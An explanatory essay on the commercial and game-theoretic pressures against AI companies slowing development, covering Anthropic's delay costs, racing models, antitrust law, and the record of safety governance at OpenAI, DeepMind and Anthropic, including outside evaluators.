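To estimate roughly how much money a delay could cost, suppose Anthropic had been due to release a model at the start of October 2026 and held it back for three months while its competitors carried on.

Observer reports that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the year to 30 September 2027. Spread evenly, that is $17.7 billion a quarter, although actual payments will start lower and rise as suppliers deliver more chips. The calculation also assumes that, with the new model, sales would have grown by 47 per cent again, from $17.0 billion to $24.9 billion. Growth had been slowing, so this assumption is generous and makes the delay look more expensive. The calculation leaves out effects on later quarters and any savings, such as smaller fees to the companies that resell Claude.

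| What customers do during the delay | Sales | Lost sales | Fixed payments plus lost sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay, and spend as much as they would have on the new model | $24.9bn | none | $17.7bn |
| Stay, but stop increasing their spending | $17.0bn | $7.9bn | $25.6bn |
| Take a fifth of current spending to rivals, with the rest unchanged | $13.6bn | $11.3bn | $29.0bn |

The right-hand column shows how much money Anthropic would have to raise or do without. It overstates the cost of the delay, because the company owes the $17.7 billion whether or not it delays. The delay costs between nothing and $11.3 billion, depending almost entirely on what customers do. The cost also depends heavily on the assumed sales growth. If sales would have grown by only 20 per cent, customers who stayed but stopped increasing their spending would cost Anthropic $3.4 billion instead of $7.9 billion.

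Anthropic could afford even the worst of these outcomes. Sales of $13.6 billion would fall about $4 billion short of the fixed payments, even before counting salaries and other costs. But the company had $146.6 billion in cash and other liquid assets, according to Asianet Newsable, and then received about $79.4 billion from the listing.

The danger is that the customers who left might never come back, in which case Anthropic would lose a further $3.4 billion every quarter at the third-quarter rate of sales. Its bills also grow. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* puts the amount due before the end of 2030 at $447.5 billion. After the first year's payments, that leaves an average of about $116 billion a year, or $29 billion a quarter, well above everything Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026. The company signed these contracts expecting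 to keep growing fast. It can absorb a single three-month delay much more easily than several years of slower progress.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's commitments are larger still, at least on paper. Altman put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years in November 2025, and the total may have changed since. The same calculation for OpenAI would be mostly guesswork, because its filing for a stock market listing is confidential and outsiders cannot see how much of this it could cancel or when the payments fall due.

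In September 2026 Altman called an OpenAI listing that year "ill-advised" and put it off until at least 2027. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reported that he gave concerns about AI safety as the reason. Yeni Şafak's explanation was more commercial, that OpenAI wanted to see how the market received Anthropic first. Both could be true. While it waits, OpenAI does not have to explain a weak quarter to public shareholders, which might make it easier to hold back a model. But postponing a share sale does not slow research, and OpenAI was meanwhile raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion from private investors, who presumably expect growth too.

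Google can more easily afford to wait because most of its income comes from advertising. If it held back a Gemini model for three months, most of its revenue would keep coming in. It also earns money from Anthropic's growth, as a supplier and a shareholder. But Google might feel that it has more to lose than an AI company does, because people who take their questions to a rival's chatbot may stop using Google's search engine.

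### The cost of going too fast

Companies can also lose money by releasing a model too soon. Anthropic told investors that it might discover a dangerous ability only after release and then have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense", as The New Republic reported. It also warned that it might not be able to insure itself. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the company as doubting that even the whole insurance industry could cover the harm from a catastrophic accident. A large enough lawsuit could cost far more than the $11.3 billion in the worked example.

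A safety problem can become a business problem even when it is disputed. In June 2026, a few months before Anthropic's listing, the US government flagged some of the company's models as dangerous. Anthropic called the flaw minor and said that rival models could do the same thing, and dozens of security executives signed a letter supporting the company (Fortune, 2026). Whoever was right, Anthropic had to defend its products to the government and its customers while preparing to sell shares.

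These losses give a company a reason to be careful, but a weaker one than the size of the danger would suggest, because much of the harm from a serious accident would fall on people who have no dealings with the company. Some would also fall on its competitors. According to KSAT, Anthropic warned that a major incident involving anyone's frontier model could bring a public backlash and strict regulation for the whole industry. Even a careful company can therefore be harmed by a rival's carelessness, but it bears the whole loss of any sales it gives up by waiting. It also loses those sales immediately, while the accident may never happen.

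A reputation for caution has some commercial value. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) recounted Amodei's argument that safety work helps Anthropic sell its models because businesses want models they can easily control and understand. Anthropic's rapid growth is consistent with this, but its models were also among the best at writing software, and nobody has separated the two effects. A customer such as a bank might also choose the more predictable of two models and still leave if that model fell a year behind. Caution could attract recruits as well, and Coxon's resignation suggests that some researchers care about it, though it does not show how many.

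Anthropic's suppliers might be expected to tolerate a short delay, partly because several of them have a stake in the company's survival. Google and Amazon are shareholders, and Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom and others agreed to buy $26 billion of shares alongside the listing. Suppliers with guaranteed minimum payments would still collect them during a short delay, but if an accident ruined Anthropic, they would lose both a customer and an investment. A long slowdown would be less welcome, because suppliers also want to sell more chips and servers. Some also don't need Anthropic to succeed. Amazon sells competing models through its cloud business, and one analyst told Fortune that Amazon would hardly suffer if the leading AI company stumbled.

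## When will competing companies slow down of their own accord?

A company chooses to slow down when it expects to lose more by continuing than by waiting. Its rivals affect both of those expected losses. Economists study this effect with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. But even a company with no rivals may take more risk than the public would want.

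### When a company cannot pay for the damage

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is about to release a model that has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a $10 trillion accident. A three-month delay would remove the danger but lose the company $11 billion in sales, roughly the worst case for Anthropic. The expected damage from releasing on schedule is $50 billion (0.5 per cent of $10 trillion), so the delay is well worth it for society as a whole.

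An accident that large would bankrupt the company, but limited liability means that its shareholders could lose only the $1 trillion their shares were worth. Their expected loss is $5 billion, which is less than the cost of waiting.

The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this situation in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). He showed that judgment-proof defendants, who cannot pay what a court orders, take too little care because they would bear only part of the damage. The problem would remain even if the law made AI companies liable for all the harm they cause. It shrinks as a company becomes more valuable, but in this example even a company worth $2 trillion would expect to lose only $10 billion and would still release the model.

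The calculation assumes that owners and managers care only about money. Executives who worry about the victims, or about their own families, have another reason to wait.

### A game between two companies

Now suppose the company has one rival. Every quarter, each company decides whether to slow down or race, without knowing the other's choice. The table shows invented profits for one quarter.

| | B slows | B races |
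|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A earns 60, B earns 60 | A earns 10, B earns 90 |
| **A races** | A earns 90, B earns 10 | A earns 30, B earns 30 |

If they play only once, A should race. It earns 90 instead of 60 if B slows, and 30 instead of 10 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and earn 30 each instead of the 60 each they would earn if both slowed, as in any prisoner's dilemma.

The result can change if the game is repeated. Suppose both companies slow down at first, but each will race forever once it sees the other race. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. Whether it keeps both companies slow depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of one dollar of profit next quarter. A company with a δ of 0.9 treats next quarter's dollar as worth 90 cents today.

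A company that always slows earns 60 + 60δ + 60δ² and so on, which adds up to 60/(1 − δ). One that cheats earns 90 in the first quarter and 30 in every later one, or 90 + 30δ/(1 − δ). Slowing pays at least as well when

δ ≥ (90 − 60)/(90 − 30) = 0.5.

If the rival takes three quarters to notice, the cheat collects 90 three times before the punishment starts. The condition becomes δ³ ≥ 0.5, so δ must be at least about 0.79.

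A company with ordinary impatience could meet both conditions. If it discounts future profits by 10 per cent a year, its δ for one quarter is about 0.98. But δ should also reflect the chance that the game will continue. Suppose a company sees a 25 per cent chance each quarter that somebody will gain a permanent lead, perhaps through recursive self-improvement, after which nothing it does will matter. Its δ falls to about 0.73, so it would keep to the arrangement if its rival could catch cheating within one quarter, but not if that took three quarters.

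Verification therefore matters most when companies think the race may soon be over. A company that waits for a rival's next product may learn about the training behind it months late, while inspectors with access to training records could find out much sooner. Some companies already make their restraint conditional on such checks. Lawfare quotes one leading developer as expecting to slow or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same.

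The grim trigger has drawbacks as a way to keep AI safe, because a single false alarm would permanently end the arrangement and start the dangerous race that both companies wanted to avoid. Repetition does not guarantee restraint either. If each company expects the other to race for ever, its own best response is to race, however patient it is.

### Why more rivals and more information can raise the risk

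Companies also choose how careful to be while they race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to its chosen safety level, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

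Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it places on a rival's success depends on a parameter called enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 is equally happy whoever succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The maximum skill determines how much a team can gain by cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which often changes the winner if skill runs from 0 to 2 but rarely does if it runs from 0 to 10. The researchers looked for the safety levels at which no team would gain by changing its own level. With skill between 0 and 2 and enmity at 1, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

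| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams raise the risk in the first row because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins. With five equal teams, each has a one-in-five chance of winning, so it expects little harm from taking extra risk. Reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the 60 per cent in the table to 20 per cent.

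Information raises the risk because teams can use it to judge when a gamble will help them win. A team that knows it is weak also knows it is unlikely to win by being careful. When everyone's skill is public, the leader can see how close the runner-up is. A leader that is 0.3 ahead sets its safety at only 0.3, because if it were any more careful, the runner-up could overtake it by dropping precautions.

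More teams can also make the contest safer. When teams know only their own skill, the weak ones take most of the risks, and they are less likely to win when there are more teams. If skill runs from 0 to 10, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 1.3 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

Verification could still help despite the result about information. Each team in this model chooses its level of safety once and cannot punish anyone later, so it can use what it learns only to decide how much risk to take. In a repeated game, information also deters cheating, because teams can punish it in later rounds. Inspectors could perhaps keep this benefit and avoid some of the danger by confirming that a company has stayed within an agreed limit without revealing how strong its models are.

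### When pacing can hold without an agreement

Twelve days after Amodei's September essay, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) published *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which models whether profit-seeking companies could pace themselves. It assumes two firms that can change speed at any moment, anywhere from a complete pause to an all-out race. Safety knowledge advances at its own steady speed, slower than racing. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that limit, a disaster can happen at any time, and going further never makes one less likely. Pausing does not end the danger immediately, because existing AI systems remain over the limit until safety knowledge catches up.

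In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profits grow at rate α when its own capability advances at full speed, and shrink at a smaller rate β when its rival's does. The firms count only their own lost profits, not the harm to anyone else. They note that firms which counted some of that harm would slow down more readily.

In this model, behaviour is an equilibrium if neither firm could do better by changing its own strategy alone. Which behaviour is an equilibrium depends on how the risk of disaster compares with two cut-offs. If g is the speed of safety progress as a share of racing speed, the lower cut-off is (1 − g)(α − β) and the upper one is (1 − g)α.

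The cut-offs are easier to follow with numbers. Suppose profits would grow by 10 per cent a year if both firms raced and by 5 per cent if both kept to the speed of safety. Suppose also that a firm which slowed alone would see its profits shrink by 5 per cent a year. (This corresponds to α = 0.3, β = 0.2 and g = 0.5.) In the simplest version, where the risk is constant beyond the line, the results are:

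| Yearly chance of disaster while racing | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below about 5% | Racing only |
| About 5% to 14% | Either racing or pacing |
| Above about 14% | Pacing, but not a race in which both firms always go flat out |

The lower cut-off is the growth that both firms give up by pacing together, here five percentage points a year. If the risk is smaller than that, each firm expects to earn more when both race than when both pace. This is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, and neither firm would want an agreement to pace, even an enforceable one. Yet a 4 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe might horrify everyone else. Companies might therefore turn down an enforceable agreement because they leave other people's losses out of their calculations, even if they are neither biased nor stuck in their habits.

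When the danger is between the two cut-offs, both firms prefer pacing, but each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A leader that slows while its rival keeps racing loses its lead and gets only a short period of safety. Above the upper cut-off, the danger is great enough that a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

Even when the risk is high, the leading company may not slow down. If its models are already far beyond what safety knowledge can handle, a pause would take too long and leave too much danger in the meantime, so the company keeps racing. A company that waits for overwhelming evidence of danger might miss its best moment to slow down.

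Fudenberg and Koh also considered progress that stays hidden until a firm deploys its model. A longer delay before deployment lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before its rival can respond. Pacing fails however short the delay if the risk is below the lower cut-off, can hold only with a short delay if the risk is intermediate, and can hold with any delay if the risk is high enough. They suggest that evaluators working inside the companies, such as METR's staff, could help by reporting progress before deployment.

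The model does not include a government, but its results suggest how one could help. Between the cut-offs, officials might only need to bring the companies together and help them check on each other. Below the lower cut-off, coordination would not be enough, and a government would have to impose a limit or make companies bear more of the harm, for instance through compulsory insurance. Paying for safety research would also help. If safety advanced at 80 per cent of racing speed instead of 50, the cut-offs in the example would fall to about 2 and 6 per cent.

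### What the models leave out

All these results depend on companies knowing what they stand to gain and lose. If the danger of racing reduces the payoff from racing alone from 90 to 50 in the two-company game, slowing becomes the best reply to a rival that slows. The companies then need reassurance more than punishment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that people who see AI competition between states as a prisoner's dilemma have underestimated what the winner of a race would risk. They may be right, but companies act on what they believe the payoffs are.

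Rivals may also disagree about who is ahead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that governments can count missiles but have only imprecise tests of AI capability. Companies have the same difficulty. A company that overestimates its rival's progress might conclude that the rival has cheated and start racing.

The repeated game and Fudenberg and Koh's model include only two firms, but the real industry has more. Suppose a third company refuses to slow and takes customers from the other two, so that each earns 45 by slowing instead of 60, while the other payoffs stay the same. The discount factor they need rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If the third company takes so many customers that slowing earns them less than 30, the arrangement is worthless to them. Not every small competitor would take this many customers, so an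 agreement could leave some companies out, but probably not one whose products customers see as a good substitute.

The models also treat each company as a single calculating person. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can stop or restart instantly and at no direct cost, which real companies can rarely do. Real executives may also misjudge the danger. In the example with cut-offs of about 5 and 14 per cent, a firm that faces an 8 per cent yearly risk but believes it is 4 per cent will race, even if its rival is willing to pace. A modest bias matters much more when the true risk is close to a cut-off, where it can decide the outcome.

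### Competition law

Companies could openly agree to slow down, but American competition law makes this risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts condemn some agreements between competitors without considering their benefits, including agreements whose only purpose is to limit output. Courts judge others by a "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. A joint promise to develop AI more slowly could look like a limit on output. Joint safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, would be much easier to defend.

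Good intentions might not protect companies from antitrust law if they agree to slow down. In 1978 the US Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers defend its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. European law poses a similar risk. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, notes that the European Union fined carmakers for agreeing not to cut emissions further than the law required.

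Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI chatbots filed the first lawsuit, claiming that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google had illegally agreed to slow down and so made paid subscriptions less valuable (The Korea Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The subscribers accept that each company is free to slow down by itself. Their evidence includes the supportive replies that the other companies' leaders posted on the day of the essay. Those replies are weak evidence of a binding agreement, but even a weak case can make company lawyers nervous.

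AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that some senators had tried earlier that year to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill.

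Most of the competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special antitrust exemption, though many wanted the authorities to explain what they would allow. The Justice Department can do this through a business review letter, in which it tells companies whether it expects to challenge a plan. One expert warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse to restrict competition. That suspicion has a basis in theory, because economists use the same repeated game to explain how a cartel can keep prices high without a contract.

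Antitrust law is an obstacle to an explicit joint slowdown, but each company can still slow down alone or admit outside evaluators. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work on safety, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can pace themselves without a contract, since each only watches the other and responds. American courts do not generally treat such matching behaviour as illegal without evidence of an agreement, though companies that discuss it beforehand may create that evidence. If Congress set the limit, companies could follow it without making an agreement among themselves.

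## Have company rules meant to put safety before profit held?

A company that expects commercial pressure can try to bind itself in advance by giving outsiders power over its managers, or by publishing conditions that a model must meet before work on it continues. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all tried something like this. Several of their rules did not hold once they became expensive to keep, though in some cases people disagree about whether the company broke a promise or corrected a mistake.

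### OpenAI's board

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit so that it would owe nothing to investors. By 2019 it needed more money for computing than donors would give, so it created a subsidiary that could take investment. Two rules were supposed to protect the original purpose. One capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit. The other gave the nonprofit's board control of the subsidiary. The board owed its duty to humanity rather than to investors, and most directors could hold no stake in the business.

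The cap was loose, since an investor who put in $10 million could still receive $1 billion. The board's power was more substantial, and four of the six directors used it to dismiss Altman on 17 November 2023. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing, had no seat on the board and heard the news only minutes before the public did.

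Some of the reasons emerged later in a lawsuit. Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued the company in 2024 over its turn towards profit, and in October 2025 his lawyers questioned Ilya Sutskever, who had been OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors. Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He had sent the independent directors a 52-page document that accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. It relied heavily on screenshots from the chief technology officer, Mira Murati. Sutskever said he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way about the dismissal.

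He was wrong about that. Within three days of Altman's dismissal, more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Microsoft had already offered Altman a job and promised places to anyone who followed him. The employees also had money at stake, because the investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. They could also have signed out of loyalty to Altman or fear for the company, so we can't tell from the number of signatures how much the money mattered.

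Sutskever testified that the directors discussed a merger that weekend that would have put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI, and that he opposed the merger. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) reports that Amodei turned it down. Sutskever also recalled that when executives warned that OpenAI would collapse without Altman, the director Helen Toner replied that letting it collapse would be consistent with its mission.

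That reply makes sense for a board whose duty is to humanity, but Microsoft's offer had weakened it. If OpenAI had collapsed, most of its staff would probably have continued the same research at Microsoft, whose board had no such duty. On 21 November the directors agreed to take Altman back. Toner, Sutskever and a third director, Tasha McCauley, lost their seats.

The episode was a good test of whether the directors could remove a chief executive against the wishes of his staff and main backer. They had the legal power to do it, but their decision was reversed in less than five days. It was a poor test of whether the board could stop a dangerous model, because nobody had asked the board to do that. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI attributed it to a breakdown of trust rather than to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner later said that Altman had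 several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, which would make the dismissal partly about safety.

### The 20 per cent pledge and the new structure

In July 2023 OpenAI had announced a team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much cleverer than themselves. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to date, spread over four years. Because the pledge didn't cover computing power secured later, it would shrink as a share of the total as OpenAI secured more. For example, if OpenAI had secured 100 units by that July and 1,000 in total by 2027, the pledge would be worth 20 units, or 2 per cent of the later total.

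The team apparently never received even that smaller amount. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and had given it far less than 20 per cent. OpenAI broke up the team the same month, less than a year after the promise. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, Leike, who had just resigned, complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had not published a schedule for providing the computing or named anyone to check on it, so an outsider could not have shown that the company was behind.

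In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, looked into the plan, and Musk made a hostile $97 billion bid for control. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge, and the restructuring took effect that October.

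The restructuring removed the caps on profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the new corporation's shares, slightly less than Microsoft. It can appoint and remove all the corporation's directors. A safety committee under the foundation can require changes to a model or halt its release. On safety questions, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.

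The restructuring therefore removed one of the two original protections and arguably strengthened the other. The directors in 2023 had no outside authority behind them, whereas OpenAI has now made commitments to two attorneys general who can take it to court. But when the new structure began, every member of the corporation's board also sat on the foundation's board, so the foundation would mostly be overseeing itself. The restructuring also did not address the reason the directors failed in 2023. OpenAI still needs its staff and computing suppliers, and if they side with the chief executive, the foundation will face the same choice between giving in and letting the staff leave.

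### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

DeepMind's founders had less bargaining power because they had already sold the company. When Google bought it in 2014, the founders secured a promise that Google would set up an ethics board and would not use DeepMind's technology for weapons. They then spent years negotiating for legal independence with a structure like a nonprofit's, arguing that no single corporation should control very powerful AI.

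The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks that year. Google had paid for DeepMind's research throughout, and in 2019 it had written off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed its parent. In 2023 Google merged the laboratory with its other main AI group, and in 2025 it dropped a public pledge not to develop AI for weapons. DeepMind never obtained the protection it wanted, so its experience doesn't show whether an independent board would have restrained it. But it suggests that founders should settle such terms before they sell, since an owner has little reason to give up control of something it already pays for.

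### Who can stop a release at Anthropic?

Anthropic's founders, who had worked at OpenAI, chose a different arrangement. Their company is a public benefit corporation, but the law gives its directors much discretion over how to balance its mission against profit. The founders also created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported in July 2023 that the founders were handing control of the board to the trustees.

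According to Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus, the trust elects and can remove a majority of the directors, and the founders' special share controls most other votes. In Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, an analysis of an earlier charter, concluded that the company could not take away the trust's power while the trust kept its special share. The two readings concern different versions of the charter, so both could be right.

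The trust does not decide whether a particular model goes on sale. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) explains that Anthropic decides this case by case, with some oversight from the board's safety and risk committee. Under the company's safety framework, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether its risk assessment is good enough and whether its plans may go ahead. The assessment needs approval from both the board and the trust only if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger rivals are already creating.

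The trust cannot itself dismiss Amodei, the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. If he ignored a danger, the trust would first have to appoint directors willing to remove him. The other decision-maker, the Responsible Scaling Officer, is not much more independent, since Anthropic gave that post to Jared Kaplan, another founder, in 2024.

Both men would lose a great deal if a delay hurt the share price. The revised prospectus lists about 245 million shares for Amodei and 242 million for Kaplan, worth roughly $20 billion each at the offer price. The founders have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, which would still leave each man with about $4 billion.

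Outside shareholders could hardly enforce the terms of the trust in court. Sharma notes that to do so, an investor or group must hold at least 10 per cent of a broad class of voting shares for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. That stake would probably be worth more than $100 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* gave before the listing.

When Anthropic filed, the two members of its safety and risk committee were the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and the same could be said of the committee. Its members know how large organisations work, and a drug company executive knows what it is like to hold back a product for testing. But they would still depend on Anthropic's own researchers to tell them that a model was dangerous.

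As far as the public record shows, the trust has never tried to block a release or remove a director over safety. If it did, its directors would face some of the pressure that OpenAI's board faced, since Anthropic's employees could leave too. But no single backer could offer jobs to Anthropic's staff and chief executive as easily as Microsoft did to OpenAI's, because Anthropic has far more cash than OpenAI had in 2023 and buys computing from several suppliers.

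### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which other leading companies soon imitated. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. Each higher level required stronger safeguards, and the models of the time were at level 2. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It allowed itself an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe with AI.

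The framework had its first serious test in May 2025, when Anthropic's evaluators found that Claude Opus 4 might help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic applied its level 3 protections before releasing the model, as it had said it would. But Anthropic had also promised to define level 4, including the tests that would give early warning of it, by the time it reached level 3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not done so.

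A spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define the abilities that would put a model at level 4, though without the detailed warning tests. The company had dropped the part of the rule that would have prepared it for its next model, but kept the part that protected the public from the current one. It had disclosed the dropped promise in a marked-up document but left it out of the main list of changes.

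Version 3.0, of February 2026, made a much larger change. The earlier framework required Anthropic to stop training if a model crossed a danger threshold without adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had replaced this trigger with more flexible responses. Anthropic also no longer promised to pause if it lacked a significant lead over its rivals. It committed instead to publish safety goals, grade its own progress towards them, and report regularly on the risks of its models.

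Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that if one careful company stopped, less careful ones would set the pace and the world would be no safer. Fudenberg and Koh's model gives this argument some support when the danger is moderate. But in the model, the leader gains by slowing alone when the danger is large enough, and a pledge to pause was meant for dangers of that size.

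Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a newsletter essay of June 2026, criticises the timing, noting that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it withdrew it. The essay does not claim that the rise in value caused the withdrawal, and the dates are weak evidence that it did, because Anthropic's value rose so steadily that any later change to the policy would have come at a higher valuation.

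The essay also makes the better argument that a promise cannot protect anyone from competition if a company drops it when keeping it becomes a competitive disadvantage. Its author accepts Kaplan's logic and finds it worrying for that reason. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had rivals, and its exception for a rogue state shows that it had considered what reckless developers might do.

Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, included version 3.0 of its framework in a list of actions he thought contradicted the company's mission. Amodei replied with a list of counterexamples, including delaying the release of a model called Mythos and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz accepts that these choices cost Anthropic a substantial amount, though he thinks outside circumstances forced some of them. The choices are good evidence that Anthropic's leaders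 will sometimes give up revenue for safety, but they don't resolve Calvin's complaint about the framework, because a rule is most useful when leaders would rather not follow it.

### Was the change learning or surrender?

A company that never revised its safety rules would be stuck with its first guesses. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that companies should treat early safety commitments much like early products, trying out imperfect rules, noticing what goes wrong and improving them, because waiting for mature research on AI's risks could take decades. He suggested that critics should worry less about whether a rule was rigorous and more about how often the company revised it and whether the company resolved the questions the rule had left open. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei,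 but these ties don't affect whether his argument is sound.

There are good reasons to let companies revise their rules. If critics treat every revision as a betrayal, companies will write rules too vague to break. Anthropic published its changes and gave reasons for the largest one, which is more than OpenAI did when it withheld its safety team's computing power. And if a company has decided it would not keep a promise, it is better to say so than to let others rely on it.

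But whether a revision reflects learning depends on the reason for it. A company learns when it finds that a test gives false alarms, or that a safeguard does nothing, and rewrites the rule to match. Some of Anthropic's revisions may well have been like that. Its stated reason for dropping the pause, however, was what competitors were doing, not a discovery that the danger was smaller or that pausing would fail to contain it. That looks more like giving in to competition than learning, even if it was the right decision.

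In November 2026, when METR reported that Anthropic's progress had sped up, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that the company seemed to have already crossed the revised framework's threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of research. Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder who leads much of its safety work, promised a report on how the company stood against its policy.

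Later that month, Anthropic delayed pretraining by six weeks, only weeks after Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that the company would not slow down on its own. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no particular incident or concern had prompted the delay and that he wanted to hold the company to a higher standard. Anthropic was therefore willing to hold back even after dropping its promise to do so. Since its leaders used their own judgement and no published condition required the delay, they remain free to decide differently about the next model.

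### Outside evaluators

When a company enforces its own rules, outsiders must take its word for whether it has kept them. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei offered to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, much as bank regulators place examiners inside large banks. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) noted that this was the only one of his three proposals that Anthropic would carry out alone, and that it was a way to let others check the company's work, not to slow it. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

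The arrangement began in October with six METR employees. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have offices, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customers' data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic worries that details of the design could leak, because evaluators may also work for other companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic may share some of these details when there is a strong reason.

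Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to remove information in certain narrow categories. METR can object publicly to a removal without revealing what was removed. Amodei had promised in September that Anthropic would not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Shortly before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could say. Anthropic apparently became more flexible during the talks, at least with METR.

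METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for assessing risks, though it says Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. Anthropic requires its evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. These rules address the most direct conflict of interest. A subtler one remains, because Anthropic chooses its evaluators, and a group that studies frontier models for a living needs companies to keep giving it access.

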